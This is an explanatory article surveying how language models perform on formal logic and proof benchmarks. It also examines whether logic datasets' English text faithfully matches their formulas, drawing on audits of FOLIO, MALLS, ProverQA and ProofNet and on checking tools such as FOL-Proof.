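Depth understates the length of these proofs because rules typically have two conditions, so the proof branches as it goes down. At depth 22, the median program is 62,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and a proof must use every rule in it, which takes far more than 22 steps.

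Since deeper queries come with longer programs, the models might have been struggling with the amount of text rather than the depth. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore ran a second test on four open-weight models, in which queries of every depth used the same programs. These are the models' average scores:

| Depth | Program grows with depth | Same program at every depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
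| 2 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Program length and depth both affect accuracy. At depth 0, where the answer depends on a single fact, the models got 99% of queries right when the program was tiny, but only 86% when it had 2,600 tokens. With the length fixed, accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10.

The test capped each response at 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models, and the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. Al-Negheimish and colleagues say a larger allowance might raise the scores. Depth 16 is how far GPT-5.5 got under these conditions, and stronger models released since then can probably go deeper.

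### Writing formal proofs

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write, check and complete formal proofs. It uses proofs because a model can guess a label but can hardly guess a twenty-line proof that a checker will accept. The proofs are written in a small language that the prompt explains, and the problems use abstract letters, so memorised facts are of little use.

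The basic writing task has 400 problems in propositional logic. Three quarters of them have at most three atomic statements, and the shortest correct proof any model found for a problem had a median length of 19 lines. Two checkers graded the proofs. The strict one enforces every rule of the language. The tolerant one repairs small slips, such as a missing bracket or B ∧ A in place of A ∧ B, but rejects any conclusion that does not follow.

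| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, outlined one proof correctly but made an error in the first lines of the formal version. In the formal language, p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃ means p₁ ∧ (p₂ ∧ p₃), so taking the left half gives p₁, but Gemini wrote p₁ ∧ p₂. The prompt states this rule, and following stated rules is a large part of deduction, so the error is more than a slip in unfamiliar notation.

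The best models have nearly solved this task. ProofGrid also has harder tasks, including some that no model solves. On a harder writing task, o3 scored only 22%.

Models are also inconsistent across related tasks. They often write proofs with an invalid step, yet reject the same step when asked to judge it alone. They evidently have the knowledge to avoid the mistake but fail to apply it while writing a proof. Even the strongest models in the study do this.

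Results on research problems are further evidence that language models do more than imitate the sound of an argument. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests models on 398 proving tasks from current theoretical computer science. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on up to 24% of them and Claude Fable 5 on up to 16%. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on tasks that were newer than its training data (26%) than on older ones (22%), so it was not simply recalling published proofs. In 2026 language models also wrote long proofs of new mathematical theorems, and the proof checker Lean accepted them.

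### Keeping track of every possibility

Many older logic tests are now too easy to reveal much about current models. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all score between 98% and 100% on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles. They score about 85% on FOLIO, where faulty items account for some of their errors. These figures come from *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harder test in Chinese.

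Students with some training in logic wrote the original problems, and language models made them harder without solving them. Two other agents, based on different models, then independently translated each finished problem into formulas, and solvers computed the answers. A human expert settled disagreements and looked for misreadings that the two translations shared.

The 195 problems of the Base set each describe a situation in about 3,300 characters, followed by four or five questions. These can ask what must be true, what could be true, or how many arrangements are possible. The 100 problems of the Hard set are longer, and have so many interlocking possibilities that no one could reasonably list them by hand. Seven models took the test at their highest reasoning settings, and the table shows four of them:

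| Model | Base, single questions | Base, whole problems | Hard, no tools | Hard, best result with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 77.6% | 13.7% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 74.2% | 15.6% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.6% | 57.9% | 4.0% | 43.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.2% | 45.6% | 3.0% | 31.3% |

All of these models date from mid-2026, and more capable ones have followed. The pattern of errors may hold for longer than the scores. Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors on Base came from listing too few or too many possibilities, while 12% to 26% came from misreading rules. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol missed valid cases at least twice as often as it added invalid ones. Another language model sorted the errors into these types, so the shares are approximate.

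Missing a case is a serious fault in deduction, because the missed case can be the countermodel. Someone who forgot Tom the postman would conclude that some bakers are sleepy by noon. A model finder avoids this by searching systematically.

Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. GLM-5.3 used a median of 53,000 tokens per Base problem, more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol and over three times as many as Claude Opus 5, but was much less accurate than both.

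### Contradictory labels and too many Unknowns

A language model can also be incoherent across several answers. When asked about a statement and its negation separately, models sometimes label the two in ways that cannot both be right.

Huang and colleagues tested this on the formulas of 204 FOLIO problems. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give a label without writing out any reasoning, so the results show the models' tendencies rather than their best performance.

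| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 63.7% | 42.2% |
| All problems labelled Unknown | 57.4% | 75.5% |
| True and False problems labelled Unknown | 41.5% | 72.6% |

GPT-5.2 answered Unknown to both a statement and its negation on 54% of the problems, even after a second prompt had told it to use Unknown only as a last resort. Only about a third of the problems really are Unknown, so at least a fifth of its answers were consistent but wrong. A consistency check can easily miss these errors, because a model that answers Unknown both times never contradicts itself.

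Pushing a model away from answering Unknown also creates errors. Huang and colleagues' method raised Claude's accuracy by 7 points, but it increased the number of Unknown problems that Claude wrongly labelled True or False from 13 to 21.

Offering "Unknown" as an answer can change a model's answers even when it is never correct. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 1,000 problems whose labels were all True or False. Half came from FOLIO and half from FLD, a set of artificial deduction problems. The models answered first with two options and then with "Unknown" as a third, which lowered accuracy by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.4-nano dropped from 62% to 23% on FLD, and from 84% to 72% on FOLIO.

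When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", the models chose the random word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The same change had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered many of the questions they avoided. With the Unknown option removed, the models got about 66% of those questions right. But guessing between True and False gives 50%, so 66% is what one would expect if the models could solve about a third of the questions and guessed the rest. Some of the Unknown answers therefore came from the prompt, and many reflected real uncertainty. The effect was smaller in larger models.

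Frontier models show a similar bias when they do reason at length. In the Prolog test, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" beyond depth 10. At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro called 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable. If a model like this labelled its own training data, it would mostly mislabel the hardest True and False items, as a pipeline does when it records a prover's timeouts as Uncertain.

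### Right answers from invalid steps

A correct label does not show that the reasoning behind it was valid. With three possible labels, even a guess is right a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, using 10,830 written solutions by ten models, the newest of which were DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. GPT-4o translated the premises and steps into formulas, and Vampire checked whether the premises entail each step. It then checked whether the correct steps are enough to prove the answer. A solution with the right answer can turn out in four ways:

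- All its steps follow from the premises, and together they prove the answer.
- Some steps don't follow, but the others still prove the answer.
- All its steps follow, but they don't prove the answer.
- Some steps don't follow, and the others don't prove the answer.

On one problem, GPT-3.5 was meant to prove that Fiona is not big but proved that Anne is big, and its answer happened to match the label. On another, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 assumed that Sally is a gorpus, though no premise supported this, and built a neat chain of steps on that assumption. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a more familiar fallacy, in which a model infers that Alex has no access because he is not a manager, although he is an engineer and engineers also have access.

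Models with similar answer scores differed a great deal in their reasoning. On artificial problems from a variant of PrOntoQA, more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions were complete and correct in every step, but Llama 3.1 8B often reached the right answer without a valid proof. The check is lenient in that it compares each step with all the premises, so a step counts as correct even if it follows only through a long argument the model never wrote.

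The audit also depends on the quality of its translations. It failed on about 1% of the artificial problems but on 32% of the solutions for FOLIO, whose sentences are more natural.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, checked each step against the particular premises and earlier conclusions that it cites, along with any background assumptions the model states. Their results for seven models on eight benchmarks include these:

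| Model and benchmark | Correct answers | Steps that failed verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, PrOntoQA | 100% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano, ProofWriter | 100% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5, PrOntoQA | 99% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5, FOLIO | 79% | 76% |

The last column is best read as an upper limit on the share of invalid steps, because a step also fails if the solver cannot decide it or if the translation is faulty. PrOntoQA needs only the simplest kind of inference, so it is unlikely that Gemini reasoned invalidly in 64% of its steps and still got 99% of the answers right. Qwen2.5 7B is listed with a 100% failure rate on one benchmark because it gave answers without any reasoning steps.

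Al-Negheimish and colleagues could check reasons more directly, because they knew which fact was wrong in each unprovable query. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of these queries but named the right fact for only 34 of them. For another 21 it named a fact that the program does prove, and for the remaining 29 its explanation was vague or absent. They saw only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may be incomplete, and used a language model to sort the explanations, checking 10% by hand. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose full reasoning is visible, did worse, mentioning the right fact in only 11% of its correct rejections.

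Any test that scores only labels would count these answers as successes. They matter more when a pipeline stores the reasoning as training data, because a filter that keeps every solution with the right label also keeps the invalid steps.

### How errors add up over many steps

A small error rate becomes a large one over a long derivation. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, a chain of n steps is entirely correct with probability pⁿ:

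| Accuracy per step | 9 steps | 22 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 83% | 64% | 13% |
| 99% | 91% | 80% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

This also helps to interpret the Prolog results. If a model answers "unprovable" whenever it loses its way, it gets all the unprovable queries right, but only those provable ones whose proofs it follows to the end. A score of 67% would then mean that it followed about a third of the proofs. If each proof had 1,000 steps, an accuracy of 99.9% per step would be enough to produce this score.

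Some problems are harder than others, so errors cluster, and the formula can underestimate how often a model completes a chain. A model that never errs on half of its problems and is 96% accurate per step on the other half still averages 98%, but it completes 70% of 22-step chains, compared with 64% if errors were independent. HyperLogic's Base set shows the same effect across questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of single questions correctly. With an average of 4.7 questions per problem, it would get about 70% of whole problems right if its errors were independent, but it got 78%. Claude Opus 5 would get 57% by the same calculation, but it got 74%.

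Models can also notice a mistake and go back. Hu and colleagues made this easier by having a solver check each step as the model wrote it. When a step failed, the model received the error report and tried again from that point. With these checks, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 54% to 80%. Some mistakes do no harm, because the proof doesn't depend on the faulty step.

The formula can also be too optimistic, since accuracy per step may fall as problems get longer. GPT-4o's scores on ProverQA without distractions, with the premises in order, allow a rough estimate. If it guesses at random when its reasoning fails, and easy, medium and hard problems take 1.5, 4 and 7.5 steps on average, its scores imply an accuracy of about 96% per step on easy problems, 95% on medium ones and 90% on hard ones. Extrapolating from the easy problems gives an expected score of about 81% on the hard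 ones, but GPT-4o scored 62%.

Errors can also cause more errors, because later steps build on earlier ones. A false intermediate conclusion may even contradict the premises, and the model could then "prove" anything with valid steps. A chain without errors can still fail if the model chooses steps that don't lead to the goal, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Why a high score is not a guarantee

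If a model labels 100,000 problems with 98% accuracy, 2,000 labels are wrong, and nothing in the data marks which ones. The wrong labels are likely to be concentrated among the hardest problems and to be disproportionately Unknown.

One remedy is to have a second model check the first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 label individual reasoning steps True, False or Unknown. They scored the labels with F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the three labels. The models' average scores ranged from 38% to 61% depending on the benchmark, compared with 84% to 94% for the prover with its imperfect translations. The models often rejected correct steps whose justification was implicit, and confused False with Unknown. Newer models would surely do better, but their verdicts would still be model answers that could be wrong. A model's stated confidence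 is not a reliable way to filter out errors either. On ProofGrid's task of filling gaps in equational proofs, many models were badly calibrated, and overconfidence was especially common.

Proofs are different because a program can check them. If a pipeline had Claude Opus 4.5 write proofs for ProofGrid's basic problems, the strict checker would reject 7% of them. The pipeline could discard those, and every proof that remained would be valid.

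Tools similarly help with the search for an answer on HyperLogic's Hard set. Every model improved by 17 to 40 points when it could write and run code, but none scored above 57%. Most wrote ordinary Python programs that tried the possible cases, even though they could have installed a solver. The models still had to turn several pages of Chinese into exact rules, and when a model got a rule wrong, the solver returned a precise answer to a different problem.

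## Does the English say what the formulas say?

A prover certifies a label for a list of formulas, but whoever solves the problem reads English. The label is right for the English version only if each sentence is *faithful* to its formula, meaning that the two have the same meaning. A prover can't test for faithfulness because it processes only formulas.

If an English sentence and its formula don't match, the error is in whichever was written second. That is the sentence in ProverGen, which starts from formulas, and the formula in LINC, which starts from English. Either way, the prover has solved a different problem from the one the reader sees, and the two problems aren't guaranteed to have the same answer.

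### Two problems from the ProverGen paper

Qi and colleagues print one complete problem from each level of ProverQA. The hard one is about a dog called Buster, and its goal, that Buster is loving, is labeled True.

Most of the premises lead to the intermediate conclusion that Buster is obedient. He follows routines but does not respond to calls, so he listens to commands. He also behaves properly, so he is well-trained, and well-trained dogs are obedient. The two other premises that matter are that Buster is "either obedient or playful, but not necessarily both" and that he is playful or loving, or both.

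The stored solution reasons that Buster is obedient, so he is not playful, so he must be loving. But "not necessarily both" normally means that both are possible. An obedient dog can then also be playful, which leaves three cases:

| Playful | Loving | Possible if he is obedient or playful "but not both"? | Possible if "not necessarily both"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
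| yes | yes | no | yes |

The second row is a countermodel, in which Buster is obedient and playful but not loving. Every premise is true as written, but the goal is false. The goal is true in the other two rows, so the right label for the English is Uncertain.

The paper does not print the formulas for this problem, but the stored solution works only if the formula has ⊕. Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote the sentences, probably chose "but not necessarily both" to express ⊕. The label would then be right for the formulas but wrong for the text. The same problem has "(but not both)" in one rule and "(or both)" in another, so a careful reader would expect a third wording to differ from "but not both", even if "either … or" alone might lead a reader to guess the exclusive meaning.

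The other problem is a worked example in the prompts that Qi and colleagues used to test models. The goal is that Paola is artistically inclined. She appreciates beauty, so she enjoys manual work. She also values attention to detail, so she can craft with her hands, which means that she has practical skills. Another premise is that she is skilled in mathematics or has practical skills, but not both. So she is not skilled in mathematics.

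Yet the text also describes her as skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined, "but surprisingly, she is actually both", which makes her skilled in mathematics after all. As written, the English premises are inconsistent, so they entail both the goal and its negation, and none of the three labels is right.

The worked solution treats the odd sentence as an ordinary "or". It concludes that Paola is not skilled in mathematics and must therefore be artistically inclined. With either ∨ or ⊕ in the formula, this inference works and the formulas are consistent, so Prover9 would not have found the contradiction, which exists only in the English. Nobody has measured whether this example affected the scores of the models that saw it.

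Both faults are in the wording of "or", which also causes errors when models translate English into formulas. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) reports the errors a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, made when translating ProverQA problems into formulas. The most common was writing ∨ for ⊕, at 30.9%, followed by leaving out "for all", at 14.3%.

This mistake can make consistent premises inconsistent. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, found that ProverQA uses "either … or" in the exclusive sense, and that an inclusive translation contributed to 17 cases of inconsistent premises. A ∨ B is weaker than A ⊕ B. Weakening a whole premise cannot create a contradiction, but weakening the condition of a rule makes the rule stronger, which can. One example is the rule that anyone who practises waltz or masters tango, but not both, has good dance skills. It permits someone who does both and dances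 badly. With ∨ in the condition, the rule forbids such a person, so a problem that contains one becomes inconsistent.

### What sixty clean problems show

ProverGen's automatic test looks for each name and predicate in the translated sentence, so it would pass both of these sentences, which contain "Buster", "obedient" and "playful". The other safeguard was a manual review of 60 problems, 20 from each level, which found no errors. Qi and colleagues take this to suggest an error rate below 2%.

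The sample is too small for that. If a share p of all problems is faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones is (1 − p)⁶⁰:

| True error rate | Chance of finding no error in 60 problems |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

Even if 2% of the problems had errors, almost one in three reviews of this size would find none. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is 4.9%, or about 73 of ProverQA's 1,500 problems. At that rate, a review of this size would have a 5% chance of finding no errors. To put the limit below 2%, the reviewers would have had to check 149 problems without finding an error. For hard problems alone, finding no errors in 20 only lowers the limit to 14%, and hard problems have the most sentences that could be wrong.

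The calculation also assumes that the reviewers would notice every error. This is doubtful, since the Buster problem was published as an example.

As another sign of quality, Qi and colleagues report that a model trained on ProverGen's data improved on ProverQA and on other tests. This is weak evidence that the wording is right, because a model could do better on ProverQA by learning that "but not necessarily both" stands for ⊕ in this dataset.

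Another check is to translate the finished English back into formulas and see whether Prover9 still gives the stored label. Canoğlu and Qara did this with five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. The result matched the label on 100% of PrOntoQA's problems and 97% of ProofWriter's, but only 78% of FOLIO's and 72% of a sample of ProverQA's hard problems. ProverQA's original formulas should give the right label every time, so the other 28% must come from bad translations, failed runs, or English that never matched the formulas. The test can't separate these causes. The translating models probably caused most of the mismatches, but the result still shows that ProverQA's sentences are much harder to translate into formulas than sentences written from templates.

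### Audits of FOLIO and MALLS

Better figures exist for datasets that start from English. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues checked formulas by hand in two datasets that researchers use to train and test translation into logic. They checked FOLIO's whole validation set. MALLS has about 28,000 sentences with formulas, all written by GPT-4, and they checked the first 100 of the 1,000 that its creators had set aside as a human-checked test set.

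Two reviewers with training in logic each reviewed half the items and then checked the other's half. On 9% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, they disagreed about whether a formula was correct, and they settled these cases by discussion.

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formulas | 42.5% | 42% |
| – badly formed | 10.5% | 3% |
| – well formed, but with the wrong meaning | 32% | 39% |
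| Ambiguous English | 17.8% | 51% |

An earlier version of the paper put the share of wrong formulas at 39% and 36%. As a control, the reviewers also checked 213 student-written formulas that an automatic grader had accepted. They found no errors, so they were not simply being too strict.

The FOLIO figure depends on what counts as an item. The 275 items are 202 single-sentence conclusions and 73 stories, each containing all the premises of a problem, about six sentences. A story counts as wrong if even one of its sentences has an incorrect formula. If every faulty item had only one such sentence, about 82% of the individual sentences would have correct formulas. The stricter count, by item, is more relevant for a prover, which needs all the premises.

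Some errors are very simple. A sentence in MALLS states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The formula has the implication backwards, so it means every relaxing vacation includes both. In a FOLIO story about a school club, "Student" appears as "Studen" in several formulas and "bonnie" once as "bonne". A prover would treat "bonnie" and "bonne" as names with no known connection. In the same story, "young children and teenagers" became an exclusive or.

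Brunello and colleagues then gave FOLIO's original formulas to Z3. Z3's answers differed from the stored labels in 18% of cases, mostly because of errors in the formulas. In about 2% the label depended on background knowledge that the text doesn't state. FOLIO's creators had used an inference engine to check for this kind of disagreement, so the released formulas may not be the ones that passed.

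The labels were more reliable. The reviewers corrected 17 of the 202 conclusions' labels, or 8.4%. The paper calls this a share of the entire dataset, but only the conclusions have labels. Wrong formulas are therefore much more common than wrong labels, and many of them evidently don't change the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses only FOLIO's text and labels, but not for anyone who trains a translator on its formulas.

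Wrong formulas also distort test scores. Brunello and colleagues had three models translate the English, and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
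| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Gemma scored barely higher than GPT-4o mini on the original FOLIO, but 13 points higher on the corrected version. Errors in the reference formulas hurt a good translator most, because the test rejects its correct formulas. Part of the gain may come from the tidier list of predicates that the corrected version also gave the models.

### Steps that pass with the wrong formula

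For checking reasoning, the most useful number is how often a formula is wrong even though the prover accepted the step. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) measured this on P-FOLIO, which adds human-written, step-by-step solutions to FOLIO's problems. The language model o3-mini translated each step into a formula, and Z3 tested whether the step followed from the premises and earlier steps the solution's writer had cited.

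Only 202 of the 386 solutions passed every check. Of the 230 steps that failed, 191 followed from the full list of premises, so the writer had usually cited too few of them. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to mistakes in the human reasoning, 11 to faulty translation and 7 to errors in the dataset.

They also drew 50 steps at random from those that had passed, and found that 4 had unfaithful formulas. In those 4 steps, Z3 had verified a different claim from the one written in English, and nothing in its output showed the mismatch. With a sample of 50, the true rate could be between about 2% and 19%.

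### Mathematics has the same problem

Formal versions of mathematical statements are often unfaithful too, even though mathematical sentences are more exact. ProofNet is a 2023 benchmark that pairs mathematical statements with formal versions in the language of the proof checker Lean. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 of these formal versions, which found that 204 (56%) were unfaithful. Of those, 104 were mathematically false, so they could not be proved. The other 100 were not false but differed in meaning from the original. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes an earlier round of corrections, which found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries.

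False formal statements are easier to find, because a program can look for a counterexample or a proof of the negation. Neither search can detect a true statement with the wrong meaning. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) discusses a ProofNet entry whose formal version covers complex vector spaces but leaves out real ones. A proof of it would be valid but would establish only part of the theorem.

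Error rates vary greatly with the care people take. *Ground False* applies the same procedure to six other benchmarks and finds that between 4.8% and 60% of entries are unfaithful. A high rate is therefore not inevitable, and ProofNet's rate is a poor guide to the rate in any other dataset.

### Sentences with more than one meaning

Faithfulness assumes that a sentence has one meaning to be faithful to. Brunello and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous if, with the list of predicates fixed, people could defend two formulas that are not equivalent. These types kept coming up:

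- **"Either … or".** If Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds, the "or" may be inclusive or exclusive.
- **"Some" with a plural.** "Some pets are not mammals" may require one such pet or at least two. FOLIO's own formulas do it both ways.
- **Lists of categories.** If algorithms "can be categorized as" three types, an algorithm may or may not be able to belong to two of them.
- **"If" in a definition.** A sentence that an organization is non-profit if it meets certain conditions may also mean that every non-profit meets them.
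- **"The".** "The cube is red" may or may not imply that there is only one cube.
- **"A" with a singular noun.** "A child has a mother" is normally about all children, but the same construction can introduce one particular child.

The reviewers chose one reading for each type of ambiguity and marked the affected sentences. They read "either … or" as exclusive, as ProverQA does. Choosing one reading makes a dataset uniform, but a model that picks the other reading still loses marks. When the reviewers left out ambiguous sentences, Gemma's score on the corrected MALLS rose from 86% to 94%.

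For a labelled problem, ambiguity matters only if it changes the label. A pipeline could write a formula for each plausible reading, run the prover on every combination, and keep the problem only if the label is always the same. Four sentences with two readings each would give 16 combinations, which a prover can check quickly for problems this small. The Buster problem would fail this test, because its label is True on the exclusive reading and Uncertain on the inclusive one. Listing the readings is the hard part, because a person or program has to notice that a sentence is ambiguous.

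### What the text leaves unstated

A faithful translation of every sentence can still give the wrong answer if the text relies on an unstated fact. The Buster problem has this fault too. Its rules are about "all dogs" that listen to commands and "all well-trained dogs", but no premise states that Buster is a dog. In the worked examples for ProverGen's translation prompt, the formulas have no predicate for the animal, only a note that x belongs to "cat", so the English sentence is about cats while the formula covers everything. A strict translator would add Dog(x) back to Buster's rules. Prover9 could then no longer prove that he is well-trained, and the goal would be Uncertain even with the exclusive "or".

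No reader would be puzzled by this, and calling the label wrong because of it would be silly. But it is hard to say in general which unstated facts a reader may assume. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues ran into this problem with legal contracts in *Know Your Limits* (2026). They started from ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements, which labels statements about a contract Entailment, Contradiction or Neutral, corresponding to True, False and Uncertain. The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts, so the team relabelled a subset by strict entailment.

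This changed 109 labels. The paper gives the subset's size as 400 in one place, but its label counts add up to 500, so the share was between 22% and 27%. Most of the changes (71) were from Entailment to Neutral. For example, one contract allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A ban on using it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause does not guarantee.

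Other cases are less clear. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues decided that this does not entail that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally, but many readers would say that speech is a way of disclosing something. The two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. A logician settled the disagreements, most of which were between Entailment and Neutral.

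Language models tend to fill such gaps without being asked. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the contracts directly, 20% of all items were Neutral ones that it labelled Entailment. When it wrote formulas and Z3 determined the label, this fell to 4%, but the opposite error, labelling Entailment items Neutral, rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. The prompt for writing formulas also asked the models to state the assumptions that the contract relied on, and they sometimes invented them. For a clause about returning materials on request, the formulas included permissions and clauses about obligations that outlast the contract, none of which was in the text.

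All this affects the label Uncertain most. When a system translates English into logic and leaves out a background fact, True or False usually turns into Uncertain, as happened to LINC with Harry and *Walden*. When a problem starts from formulas, the reader's background knowledge can act as an extra premise and settle a goal that the formulas leave open. If the premises say only that Rex is a poodle, Prover9 will label the goal "Rex is a dog" Uncertain, but readers will call it True.

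Qi and colleagues looked for one effect of this kind by removing the universal rules from 60 problems. The pipeline had chosen these rules because they agree with common sense. GPT-4o's accuracy against the original labels fell from 68% to 45%, so it mostly did not supply the missing rules itself. The experiment doesn't show how often common sense settles a goal labelled Uncertain.

The cleanest solution is to write the missing fact into the problem. FOLIO's annotators did this for some facts about geography, and Brunello and colleagues store the missing knowledge as a separate formula when a label depends on it. Wang and colleagues rewrote some of their Neutral statements so that they no longer depended on an unstated assumption. All three methods require a person to decide what the text takes for granted.

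### Back-translation and model judges

Reading everything by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate the comparison. One method is *back-translation*, in which a model turns the formula into English and the English back into a formula, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Another is to show a model the sentence and the formula and ask whether they match.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, compared both methods with a tool of their own. They took correct formulas and made one change to each, such as removing a negation or reversing an implication. Besides formulas from ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, they used LongFaithCheck, a set of 2,000 long sentences that they wrote to be difficult. Each cell gives the share of correct formulas that the method accepted, followed by the share of altered ones that it rejected:

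| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 90% / 22% | 94% / 16% | 1% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 80% / 98% | 95% / 98% | 99% / 50% |
| Majority of three judges | 99% / 61% | 97% / 65% | 100% / 27% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Back-translation did badly because it tests whether the model is consistent, and better models won't entirely remove this problem. If a model accurately translates a wrong formula into English and back, the formula comes back unchanged and passes. The error can't be caught without a further step that compares the new English with the original sentence. Back-translation can also miss a mistake that the model makes in both directions. A model that writes "but not necessarily both" for ⊕ may well read the same phrase as ⊕.

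The judges in this test were small models from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Stronger models find errors that careful people miss. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that mathematicians formalized and reviewed by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found real mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another 7, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption the theorem needs to be true.

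Model judges also miss errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses a two-stage review, with Claude Opus 5.5 in the first stage, that misses about one in six of the errors that people confirmed. A majority of those people also accepted at least three formal statements that Lean shows to be unfaithful. In *Fyan* (2026), a model checks a statement part by part instead of giving a single verdict. It raised 39 false alarms when measured against the original labels of a 300-item test. After a second check changed 56 of the labels, only 10 of its alarms were still false. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct labels, but these come from the same fallible process.

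A more modest use of a judge is to decide what people should read first. Brunello and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B mark each formula as right, wrong or unclear, and suggest corrections. A reviewer who never makes mistakes and starts with the doubtful formulas would have to read 20% of FOLIO's formulas to get 90% of them correct. In random order and without the suggestions, the reviewer would have to read 76%. Gemma marked about half of the formulas as right, and more than 97% of those were correct.

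### FOL-Proof: comparing a formula with a grammar

Clark and Katz's own tool does not ask a language model for a verdict. It works out what a sentence can mean from a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand, the English Resource Grammar:

1. A parser uses the grammar to find possible analyses of the sentence, 20 at most by default.
2. Another program works out which quantifiers and negations can apply to which parts, up to 120 readings in all.
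3. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula.
4. Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of these.

"Every student saw a teacher", for instance, produces one formula in which each student saw some teacher, possibly a different one each, and another in which every student saw the same teacher. FOL-Proof accepts either. It rejects a formula only if it has searched all the readings its rules can handle and none matches. If the search is incomplete or Z3 can't decide, FOL-Proof abstains.

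The perfect scores in the table partly result from how Clark and Katz chose the formulas. FOL-Proof abstained on 22% of ProofWriter's correct translations, so the 4,297 in the comparison were apparently ones it could handle. On translations written by language models, which are a fairer test, its verdicts matched the reference at least 99.7% of the time on each of the four datasets.

Abstaining leaves more questions unanswered when problems have many sentences. Clark and Katz built a pipeline that answers a question only if FOL-Proof has certified every premise and the question itself. All of its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter's questions, 70.2% of RuleTaker's and 56.7% of PrOntoQA's. This is less of a problem for a data generator than for a system that has to answer users, because a generator can discard the unanswered problems and make more. However, the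 remaining problems would be those with the plainest sentences.

FOL-Proof's certificates rest on the assumption that every reading produced by the grammar and the fixed rules is one the sentence really has. That assumption sometimes fails. For sentences like "Some baker is not sleepy", the grammar allows a reading in which "not" applies to the whole sentence, so that no baker is sleepy. Hardly any speaker would mean this, but five such formulas in LongFaithCheck received certificates. A similar effect accounts for all 42 wrong acceptances on PrOntoQA. A certificate therefore guarantees only that a formula matches some reading the grammar permits, which may not be the one the writer meant.

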